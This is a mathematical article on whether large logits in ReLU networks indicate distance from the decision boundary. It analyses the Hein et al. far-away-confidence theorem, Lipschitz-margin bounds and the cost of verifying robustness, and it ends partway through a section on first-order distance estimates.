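# Logit magnitude and distance to the decision boundary in ReLU networks

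## Logits, decision boundaries and the distances involved

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. For each input, it computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. The predicted class changes when an input moves across this boundary.

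One version of the claim that large logits mean an input is far from the decision boundary is exactly right for a linear classifier. How much of it holds for a deep network depends on which logit quantity and which distance one means. This matters when people take large logits as a sign that a case is easy or a prediction safe. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the distance to the boundary as proportional to the largest logit. In support, it cites *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), but the theorem in that paper is about a network's confidence along rays that extend to infinity, not the distance to the boundary.

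### How a ReLU classifier reaches a decision

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. This operation is called an affine map. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), to each entry t, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. The last layer's K outputs are the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x).

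The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The largest probability is the softmax confidence. Exponentiation preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the decision would be the same without the softmax.

A ReLU network is continuous, and it is affine on each of finitely many linear regions of its input space. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), so each ReLU multiplies by 1 or 0 and the layers combine into a single affine map, f(x) = Vx + a. All inputs with the same on/off pattern share the same V and a. These inputs satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit, so they fill a flat-sided region, and a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns.

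Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to do by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. At the input (1, 2) the first hidden layer produces (1, 2, 0), the second also produces (1, 2, 0), and the output is −1. Throughout the surrounding wedge, where the first coordinate is positive and the second is larger still, the output is minus the first coordinate. At (2, 1) one unit of the second layer has switched off, and the output is now minus the second coordinate. This network has seven on/off patterns but only three different affine functions, so the number of "linear regions" depends on what one counts. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Hein and colleagues work with the polytopes that belong to on/off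 patterns, and that is the useful sense for questions of distance. (Strictly, a polytope is bounded. Some linear regions go on forever.)

### Four quantities that pass for "logit magnitude"

Write c for the predicted class. At least four different numbers go by the name of logit size or magnitude:

- the maximum logit, max_k f_k(x);
- the norm of the logit vector, √(f₁(x)² + … + f_K(x)²);
- the logit margin, f_c(x) minus the largest of the other logits;
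- the negative free energy, −F(x) = τ log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/τ), where τ > 0 is a constant called the temperature.

The maximum logit became a standard score for spotting unfamiliar inputs after *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it under the name MaxLogit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the free energy for the same purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The logit margin is more directly related to the decision. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define the boundary of a class as the set where its logit margin is zero. The maximum logit, the free energy and the logit norm have no fixed value on that boundary. For example, two logits of −10 and −10.1 have a norm above 14 but a margin of 0.1.

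It is easy to slip from one quantity to another. Akhavan Attar and colleagues discuss the magnitude of the logit vector at the start of the appendix where they state their proportionality, but their formula uses the maximum logit.

The maximum logit and the negative free energy, at least, are close relatives. The sum inside the logarithm is no smaller than its largest term and no larger than K copies of it. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

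max_k f_k(x) ≤ −F(x) ≤ max_k f_k(x) + τ log K.

The same one-line argument appears in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017). With τ = 1, the slack is at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Akhavan Attar and colleagues conclude that the negative free energy is an increasing function of the maximum logit. This is a little too strong, because the order can flip when the maximum logits of two inputs differ by less than the slack. For example, logits of (5, 0, 0) give a negative free energy of 5.01, while (4.9, 4.9, 4.9) give 6.00. The second input has the larger negative free energy despite its smaller maximum logit, and it is exactly on the decision boundary because all three classes tie.

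Softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits, since dividing its numerator and denominator by exp(f_c) gives 1 / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − f_c). With two classes it is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit margin. It saturates quickly, reaching 0.993 at a margin of 5 and 0.99995 at a margin of 10, which is one reason people turn to the raw logits. Liu and colleagues show a familiar and an unfamiliar image with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative free energies of 11.19 and 7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the confidence equals the free energy F(x) plus the maximum logit. Because both confidences are so close to 1, the maximum logits are within about 0.02 of 11.19 and 7.11, so nearly the whole gap in free energy between the two images is a gap in maximum logit.

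### Three distances

Boundary distance is a length in input space. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the size of the smallest change δ for which x + δ gets a different predicted class from x. An image's boundary distance depends on the norm used to measure that size. The Euclidean norm, ℓ₂, is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all pixels, while the maximum norm, ℓ∞, is the size of the largest change to any one pixel.

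Feature-space distance is a length inside the network. All the layers before the last turn x into a list of numbers h(x), the last hidden representation, and the last layer computes f_k = w_k·h(x) + b_k from it. In the space of such representations, classes i and j tie along a hyperplane, a flat surface. For a predicted class i, the distance from h(x) to the nearest of these hyperplanes is

min over j ≠ i of (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

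The formula is exact and takes almost no computation. If all the norms ‖w_i − w_j‖ are equal, the logit margin is a constant times this distance, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. The logit margin can therefore measure a true distance in a deep network, but that distance is in feature space. One unit of movement there may correspond to a faint or a drastic change in the image, and some points in feature space correspond to no image at all.

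Distance from the training data is the distance from x to the nearest training input. Hein and colleagues use it in a side result about radial basis function networks, a different type of classifier whose confidence provably approaches uniform across the classes as this distance grows. This distance does not depend on the decision boundary, so a training image is at distance zero however near or far the boundary is.

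### The linear classifier, where the reading is correct

Take two inputs, two classes and no hidden layers:

f₁(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and f₂(x) = −x₁ − x₂ + 6.

The difference f₁ − f₂ is w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At the point (2, 1) the logits are 8 and 3, so the margin is 5. The Euclidean length of w is 5, so the distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = 5/5 = 1. Moving one unit from (2, 1) in the direction opposite to w confirms this, because it leads to (1.4, 0.2), where both logits are 4.4. At (3, 4) the logits are 19 and −1, so the margin is 20 and the distance is 4. The distance is one fifth of the margin everywhere in the plane.

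Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) give the general proof, for any ℓ_p norm, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. A change δ that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ‖δ‖_p is at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, and some δ attains that length. For the maximum norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, and the distance from (2, 1) is 5/7.

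With more than two classes, the logit gap between the top class and each other class has its own divisor, and the nearest boundary is the one with the smallest ratio of gap to divisor. For example, the boundary with a class whose gap is 3 and divisor is 3 (ratio 1) is nearer than the boundary with a class whose gap is 2 and divisor is 1 (ratio 2).

Even here, the maximum logit is not proportional to the distance from the boundary. Moving from (2, 1) to (−18, 16), parallel to the boundary, changes the logits to 13 and 8. The margin is still 5 and the distance still 1, but the maximum logit has risen from 8 to 13. At (1.4, 0.2), which is on the boundary, the maximum logit is 4.4, whereas proportionality would require zero. Proportionality does hold in the special case of two classes with f₂ = −f₁, where the maximum logit is half the margin. Continuing along the same line takes the input arbitrarily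 far from any training set while keeping it exactly one unit from the boundary, so distance from the training set and distance from the boundary are different quantities.

Within one linear region, a ReLU network is also a linear classifier, with that region's V and a, so the same division gives a candidate for the distance to the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues proved that the candidate is the true distance whenever it is no larger than the distance from x to the edge of its region. If the region ends sooner, the network switches to a different affine map before the candidate distance is reached, and the decision boundary may be nearer or farther than the candidate. The regions were small in the normally trained one-hidden-layer networks that Croce and colleagues plotted.

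### Shifting and rescaling the logits

Two edits to the last layer change the logits and leave every decision alone. One adds the same amount to all the biases. The other multiplies all the weights and biases by 10. For the point (2, 1) above, with τ = 1:

| | Original | 100 added to both logits | Last layer × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 8 | 108 | 80 |
| Norm of the logit vector | 8.54 | 149.24 | 85.44 |
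| Logit margin | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Negative free energy | 8.01 | 108.01 | 80.00 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Boundary distance (ℓ₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The argument also holds for nonlinear networks. In any network, the boundary between classes i and j is where f_i(x) = f_j(x), and adding a constant to both logits or multiplying both by 10 does not move it.

Software routinely subtracts the largest logit from all of them before computing a softmax, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the subtracted amount must be put back when computing the free energy, as the formula in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to plant-disease classifiers, lists as an advantage of the free energy that it keeps the absolute logit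 magnitude, which softmax normalises away. That may well help with unfamiliar inputs, but the common level of the logits does not affect where the decision boundary lies.

The shift can also vary with the input. Adding the same function s(x) to every logit leaves the decisions unchanged, but it can produce any ranking of the inputs by maximum logit. It also leaves the usual training loss, cross-entropy, unchanged, because that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which the shift does not affect. If the maximum logit tracks boundary distance in a trained network, that is an empirical fact about the network that neither the geometry nor the loss guarantees.

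Rescaling is less of a problem because it multiplies every margin by the same factor, which preserves the order of inputs by margin within one network. But it means we cannot call a margin of 50 "far" without knowing the divisor, or compare raw margins between two networks.

### What the exact distance costs

Computing a logit margin takes one forward pass, while finding the distance to the decision boundary requires searching all the linear regions that might contain a nearer boundary. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that checking robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. They also proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the ℓ₁ distance within a factor of roughly ln n for a network with n neurons. Reluplex, an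 early exact solver, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

Solvers have improved greatly since, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. One of their benchmarks uses small photographs from 100 classes and two networks, the larger of which is close to ResNet-18, a modest standard image classifier. The benchmark leaves out images that a simple bounding method can settle, and solvers get 100 seconds for each remaining image. In that time, they try to determine whether any change within one fixed radius alters the class. Finding the distance to the decision boundary requires repeating this test at different radii.

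Adversarial attacks, which search for a small change that flips the class, need less computation but give only an upper limit on the distance, and Ngnawé and colleagues consider even those too slow for checking each input in live use. The logit margin can be read directly from the prediction's logits. For many purposes, such as flagging the most fragile decisions, the margin only has to rank inputs in the same order as their distances to the boundary, without being proportional to those distances. Ngnawé and colleagues call this matching order margin consistency.

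## What the theorem on far-away inputs proves

The claim that boundary distance is proportional to the maximum logit comes from an appendix in which Akhavan Attar and colleagues explain why softmax confidence saturates. They write that a neural network's logits usually get larger as the input gets farther from the boundary, cite Hein and colleagues for this, and then put the relation as a formula:

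δ(x) ∝ max_k f_k(x),

where δ(x) is the boundary distance. Their argument needs the formula. An input at distance d and another at distance 10d can both have a softmax confidence of almost 1. The negative free energy keeps growing with the maximum logit, so on this account it still tells the two inputs apart, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues call it a "faithful proxy" for the distance.

Besides the citation, they offer a map of the negative free energy of a three-layer network, which they trained on points in the plane that form two concentric classes. In the map, the negative free energy rises with distance from the boundary. This is evidence about one small network, and the layout is special because a point in the outer class gets farther from the boundary by moving outward. For that class, the map cannot distinguish between growth with distance from the boundary and growth as inputs go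 to infinity, and the theorem is only about the latter.

No other paper seems to cite the theorem for a claim about distance to the decision boundary. In their main text, Akhavan Attar and colleagues themselves cite it for roughly what it proves, that inputs far from the training data can get confident softmax outputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) presents it as a result about infinitely many high-confidence inputs, and *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to the unbounded outermost linear regions. The looser idea that confidence rises with distance from the boundary does appear in other papers, but without the citation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) uses it to describe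 a figure, and *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with the word "intuitively".

Ding and colleagues have evidence that the norm of the logit vector is proportional to ‖z‖, the distance of the last hidden representation z from the origin of feature space, rather than to its distance from a decision boundary. They argue that the logit norm lies between σ_min‖z‖ − ‖b‖ and σ_max‖z‖ + ‖b‖, where b holds the last layer's biases and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of its weights. The lower limit cannot hold for every z, because with 512 features and 10 classes the weights send at least 502 dimensions of feature space to zero. In the image classifiers they measured, the logit norm and ‖z‖ rose together, and ‖b‖ was only about 2–4% of σ_max. Ding and colleagues treat the two distances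 as different quantities and propose replacing one with the other in the training loss.

### Every ray ends in one linear region

The theorem is about scaling an input x by an increasingly large number α. The points αx form a ray from the origin through x. Hein and colleagues first prove a lemma that, for every x, some linear region contains αx for all sufficiently large α.

The proof uses the facts that linear regions are convex and that there are finitely many of them. Because a region is convex, it contains the segment between any two of its points. If a ray is in some region at α = 3 and again at α = 7, it is in that region for every α in between. A ray therefore never returns to a region it has left. With R regions, it changes region at most R − 1 times, and after the last change it stays in the same region.

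*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls the linear region where the ray stays the "outer linear region". The proof doesn't depend on starting at the origin, so the same argument works for any straight path outward. *Know Your Limits* (2020), for instance, applies it to an input in which only one coordinate grows.

### One logit outgrows the others

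Let V and a be the matrix and constants of the affine map on that last region, and let v_k be the row of V for class k. The theorem's only condition is that the matrix of the affine map has no two identical rows in any linear region. Then for almost every x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Once the ray has reached its last region, each logit is a straight-line function of α: f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k.
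2. Let c be the class with the largest slope v_k·x. The gap between its logit and that of another class j is α(v_c − v_j)·x + (a_c − a_j). The second term is fixed. If no other class shares the largest slope, the first term grows without limit, and so does every one of the gaps.
3. The softmax probability of c is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one term in the sum for each other class. As the gaps grow, the sum goes to 0 and the probability goes to 1.

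The qualifier "almost every" is needed because ties can occur in step 2. Classes c and j have the same slope only if (v_c − v_j)·x = 0. Since the rows v_c and v_j differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so the exceptions together also have zero volume.

Rashid and colleagues proved the converse of the last step, that softmax confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if the gap between the largest logit and every other logit goes to infinity. They conclude that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, because rescaling each hidden representation to a standard size keeps the logits bounded. The theorem still applies to networks with batch normalisation, which keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on inputs arbitrarily far from it.

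The theorem puts no limit on how large α has to be. With K classes, confidence is at least 1 − ε once the logit margin reaches log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε), which is 9.1 for ten classes and 99.9% confidence. The α required to reach that margin depends on how much the largest logit slope along the ray exceeds the second largest. Give or take the effect of the constants, an α of about 9 is enough if the difference is 1, but it has to be about 900 if the difference is 0.01.

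### Three rays through a linear classifier

The linear classifier from the previous section, with f₁(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and f₂(x) = −x₁ − x₂ + 6, meets the theorem's condition because it has a single linear region and the two rows of its weight matrix differ. Each input's distance to the decision boundary is exactly one fifth of its margin. The table below lists two points on each of three rays.

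| Input | Maximum logit | Logit margin | Softmax confidence | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × (2, 1) | 8 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 10 × (2, 1) | 71 | 95 | 1.000 | 19 |
| 10 × (5, −4) | −4 | 15 | 1.000 | 3 |
| 100 × (5, −4) | −94 | 105 | 1.000 | 21 |
| 10 × (4, −3) | −4 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 100 × (4, −3) | −94 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |

Along (2, 1), the margin, distance, confidence, maximum logit and negative free energy all increase, as the proportionality claim would suggest. Along (5, −4), both logits fall, one twice as fast as the other. The margin and the distance still increase and the confidence tends to 1, as the theorem requires, but the maximum logit and the negative free energy tend to minus infinity. The theorem constrains only the gaps between logits, so it does not imply that the maximum logit is larger for far-away inputs, let alone that it is proportional to the distance.

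The ray along (4, −3) is one of the exceptions that "almost every" allows for. It runs parallel to the boundary, so the two slopes are equal and the confidence stays at 0.993 however far the input moves along the ray.

### What the theorem leaves out

The decision boundary appears in neither the statement nor the proof. Hein and colleagues wanted to show a defect in ReLU networks. A classifier should have low confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data, but a ReLU network almost always has high confidence on them if they are far enough away. It is therefore a mistake to read this warning as evidence that large logits mean a safe distance from the boundary. The theorem doesn't depend on the training data either. A ray eventually leaves any bounded set, including any training set, and the theorem also holds for a network with random weights. Croce and colleagues, including Hein,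 do have a result about boundary distance, but it is purely local and concerns inputs that are closer to the boundary than to the edge of their linear region.

The theorem does not apply at finite distances either. Before a ray reaches its last region, the network's confidence along it can rise and fall, and the predicted class can change any number of times. Even in the linear example, the ray through (2, 1) starts in class 2 and crosses the boundary at α = 0.5. Within a single region, each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray, but *Know Your Limits* notes that the probabilities need not change as steadily. A class whose logit is rising can lose probability because another logit is rising faster.

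The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between two inputs, which are what people usually want from a logit. Two photographs are almost never multiples of each other, so they lie on different rays, which may end in different regions with different slopes. The theorem gives the same limit, 1, for nearly all rays and doesn't rank them.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. A photograph with one fully bright pixel cannot be scaled up at all without leaving this range, and one whose brightest pixel is 0.8 allows an α of at most 1.25. When Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up noise images, most of the results were no longer valid images. The survey likewise notes that arbitrarily high confidence cannot be reached on a bounded domain.

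The proof also depends on activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. Rocha and colleagues warn that people overstate the theorem's scope, because many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU. GELU is a rounded version of ReLU that approaches zero for large negative inputs and a straight line for large positive ones. A single GELU unit therefore flattens out in one direction, but when Rocha and colleagues measured a whole GELU network, its output diverged in both.

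### The nearest true statement about distance

A result about distance to the decision boundary follows from the same setting. The derivation below is not in the paper by Hein and colleagues, but it needs only standard facts about ReLU networks.

Let m(x) be the logit margin, and let m₀(x) be the margin of the same network with every bias set to zero. Without biases, multiplying the input by any α > 0 multiplies the output of every layer by α, because ReLU(αt) = α·ReLU(t). Therefore m₀(αx) = α·m₀(x).

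Putting the biases back changes the logits by a limited amount. The first layer's biases shift its outputs by a fixed quantity, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. The next layer can magnify the shift by no more than the norm of its weight matrix, and then adds biases of its own. After finitely many layers the total is still finite, and the limit is the same for every input. Hence there is a constant C such that m(x) and m₀(x) never differ by more than C, and

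m(αx) ≥ α·m₀(x) − C.

The last ingredient is the Lipschitz constant L of the margin, the most that the margin can change per unit of movement. It is finite because the network has finitely many affine pieces. The margin is zero on the decision boundary, so a path from αx to the boundary must be at least m(αx)/L long. Putting the two together gives

boundary distance at αx ≥ (α·m₀(x) − C) / L.

This lower bound is positive when m₀(x) > 0 and α > C/m₀(x). The distance also has an upper bound. If y is any point on the boundary, the distance from αx to the boundary is at most the distance from αx to y, which is at most α‖x‖ + ‖y‖. So along a ray with m₀(x) > 0, the distance lies between two increasing linear functions of α. The margin also lies between two such functions, α·m₀(x) − C and α·m₀(x) + C.

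The requirement m₀(x) > 0 is equivalent to the theorem's condition. Dividing f(αx) = αVx + a by α and letting α grow leaves Vx. The network without biases also outputs Vx for x, because the biases make only a bounded difference. Therefore m₀(x) is the difference between the largest slope and the second largest, and it is positive exactly when a single class has the largest slope in step 2 of the proof. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) calls the limit Vx the recession function. Computing it takes one forward pass. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026), which uses a network's output as a statistical test, relies on the recession function to certify that the test will detect a given kind of error in a risk model once there is enough data.

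The derivation also covers GELU networks. GELU and ReLU never differ by more than 0.17, so replacing one with the other adds a bounded amount at each layer, as the biases do. The output of a GELU network therefore stays within a fixed distance of the output of the same network with ReLU and no biases, and its magnitude grows without bound in any direction where the ReLU network has a nonzero slope. This fits the measurement by Rocha and colleagues.

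What does not follow is a common exchange rate between margin and distance. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the logits

f₁(x) = 4·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 and f₂(x) = 0.

At (10, 0) the margin is 39, and the nearest boundary point is (0.25, 0), at a distance of 9.75. At (0, 10) the margin is 9, and the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at a distance of 9. The ratio of margin to distance stays at 4 on the first ray and 1 on the second, however far out the input is. The input (2.5, 0) also has a margin of 9, but it is 2.25 from the boundary. With C = 1 and L = √17 ≈ 4.12, the lower limit is 9.46 at (10, 0), close to the true distance. At (0, 10) it is 2.18, about a quarter of the true distance, because the same L applies in every direction and is set by the steepest part of the network.

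### When the logits stop growing

The same small network violates the theorem's condition in the quadrant where both inputs are negative. Both hidden units are off there, so f₁ is −1 and f₂ is 0 throughout the quadrant, and both rows of V are zero and therefore identical. The margin is 1 at both (−10, −10) and (−100, −100), although the distance to the boundary grows from 10.25 to 100.25.

A network with a single input shows that this can happen with the units on as well as off. Let

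h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5,

and let f₁ = h and f₂ = 0. The graph of h is a tent. It is flat at −0.5 up to x = −1, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0, falls back to −0.5 at x = 1 and stays there. The network predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and class 2 everywhere else, so its decision boundary consists of those two points.

At x = 2 the output h is −0.5 and the boundary is 1.5 away. At x = 100 the output is still −0.5, but the boundary is 99.5 away. Both points have a margin of 0.5, a maximum logit of 0 and a softmax confidence of 0.62, which never rises however large x becomes. The margin is also 0.5 at x = 0, in the middle of the tent, so the same margin occurs at distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 99.5 from the boundary. The derivation doesn't help here, because m₀ is zero in both directions and the lower bound on the distance is negative.

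To the right of x = 1, all three units are on and their slopes, 1, −2 and 1, cancel. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* gives a general formula for what remains. If the linear growth of a network with one hidden layer cancels, then along almost every ray the output settles at the final constant plus the sum of a_k·b_k over the units that stay on, where b_k is a unit's bias and a_k its output weight. For the tent this gives −0.5 + 1·1 − 2·0 + 1·(−1) = −0.5, which matches its value to the right of x = 1. The formula comes from a proof that a network with one hidden layer cannot fit a pattern of classes in three-dimensional space in which the label flips whenever one coordinate changes sign. If such a network did fit the pattern, its output would have to stop growing in every direction.

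Hein and colleagues call their condition very weak. They find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output were constant anyway, and they add that a violation would exempt only the inputs in the region where it occurs. This seems fair for the right-hand side of the tent, where a violation requires exact cancellation. If the last of the three slopes is 0.99 instead of 1, h falls by 0.01 per unit beyond x = 1, and the theorem applies again on that side. But confidence rises slowly, to 0.82 at x = 100 and 99.9% only at about x = 642. If the slope is 1.01 instead, h rises and a new piece of decision boundary appears at x = 51, which cuts the distance at x = 100 from 99.5 to 49.

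The left-hand side is harder to dismiss, because the network is flat there with every unit off, and small changes to the weights do not alter that. The same thing can happen in larger networks. Suppose that the first layer of a plain ReLU network has no more units than there are inputs, and that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Then there is always a direction in which all of the units eventually switch off, and the same is true of all directions close enough to it. Beyond that point the whole network is constant, whatever its later layers do. A first layer with 300 units on images of 28 × 28 pixels normally has such directions, so taken literally the theorem's condition fails for that network. However, these directions are extremely rare. If the weight vectors are at right angles to one another, such directions make up one part in 2³⁰⁰ of the total, and Hein and colleagues'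 conclusion can still hold for the rest. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero, does not have this problem because its units never switch off.

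## When a large logit margin guarantees a large distance

One step in the previous section's lower bound works for any input, near or far. If m(x) is the logit margin and L its Lipschitz constant, then

boundary distance ≥ m(x) / L.

This inequality is the result to cite for the idea that large logits mean a distant boundary. It uses the margin, not the maximum logit, and it gives only a minimum distance, so a point with a small margin can still be far from the boundary. For the linear classifier with f₁ − f₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, L is 5 and the two sides of the inequality are equal. For a deep network, L is hard to compute, and the upper bounds usually used in its place are so large that the guaranteed distance can be tiny.

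### Where the bound and its √2 come from

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a local version of the bound. Let g_j = f_c − f_j be the gap between the predicted class c and another class j. Along a straight path from x to x + δ, the gap changes by the accumulated effect of its gradient. Hölder's inequality limits this change to ‖δ‖_p times the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q on the path, and the class cannot switch to j until the change has used up the whole gap. So for any radius R, no δ shorter than

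min( R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / M_j(R) )

changes the predicted class, where M_j(R) is the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q within distance R of x. One may pick whichever R gives the best guarantee. A larger R leaves room for a longer distance, but it also takes in more places where the gap may be steep.

The theorem assumes logits with continuous derivatives, and Hein and Andriushchenko tested it on a smoothed version of ReLU. The argument also works for ReLU itself, because a ReLU network is continuous and piecewise affine, so the change in its output along a path is the sum of the changes on the pieces.

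Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, start instead from a single constant L_F for the whole logit vector, which moves by a length of at most r = L_F‖δ‖₂ when the input moves by δ. Their guaranteed distance is m(x) / (√2·L_F). The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top logit falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2. The logit vector then moves by a length of r, because the squares add up to r², and the margin shrinks by √2·r. Lowering only the top logit by r would shrink the margin by r. If L is the constant of the margin itself, no √2 is needed. In the linear example, the weight matrix with rows (2, 3) and (−1, −1) stretches a vector by at most 3.86, so the bound at the point (2, 1) is 5 / (√2 × 3.86) ≈ 0.91, compared with a true distance of 1.

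Tsuzuku and colleagues used another version in their experiments. It divides each logit gap by L_h‖w_c − w_j‖, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of only the layers before the last. The result is the feature-space distance divided by L_h, so a feature-space distance guarantees a minimum input distance if L_h is known.

### Why the guarantee is often tiny

The standard way to get an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. This bound can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the second by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers multiply every input by 10, so the true constant is 10.

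Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the waste in a normally trained classifier of small images. The median guaranteed distance was 0.012, enough to rule out a change of one grey level in about nine pixels. The median change that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as long. They split the difference into three factors:

- The computed constant was 39.9 times the largest gradient norm they could find anywhere.
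- That norm was 1.13 times the largest they could find near the input.
- The attack's distance was 1.82 times the margin divided by this local norm.

Hein and Andriushchenko objected to global constants for a different reason, which is that a good classifier is almost flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions set the global constant even for inputs in the middle of a flat region. In the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, this effect accounts for only the factor of 1.13, although their search may have missed some steep places. Most of the loss came from multiplying layer constants.

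Training can remove much of it. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L_F to every logit except the correct one during training, so the loss is low only if the correct class wins by enough to guarantee a distance of c. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median guaranteed distance rose to 1.02, more than the 0.97 at which the attack typically succeeded against the ordinary network. The method worked less well on a 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers, where it guaranteed a distance of 0.029 for just over half of the test images and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Some later networks avoid the problem because they are designed to keep the gradient norm at 1.

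### Local constants are expensive

A constant that covers only the neighbourhood of x gives a better guarantee. For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko got local constants up to eight times smaller than global ones. They note that the computation their method needs grows rapidly with depth, because it has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard in general. They also gave the first method that computes it exactly for the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, using mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute upper bounds by semidefinite programming and give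 a test that can confirm a bound is exact. Their optimisation problems become intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

The alternative is to estimate the local constant by sampling. The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random points within a distance R of x, compute the gradient norm of the gap at each one, and keep the largest.
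2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit, to the list of largest values. Its location parameter is the estimate of that limit.
4. Divide the gap by the estimate, and report R if the result is larger than R.

The CLEVER score has the form of the local bound, but it is not a guarantee, because the sample may miss the point where the gradient is largest. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) ran CLEVER with only 20 gradient evaluations per class on inputs close to the boundary. On four image classifiers, the supposed lower bound exceeded the best known distance for 32% to 67% of the inputs. The test was harsh, since the recommended number of evaluations is about half a million, but it shows how much the score depends on that number. In *On Extensions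 of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) added a version that uses second derivatives. Its formal guarantee requires a twice-differentiable classifier, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

### The first-order distance estimate

The cheapest option is to use the gradient at x alone. Near x, the gap to class j is approximately g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x)·δ. The shortest δ that brings this to zero points straight against the gradient, and its Euclidean length is

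g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖₂.

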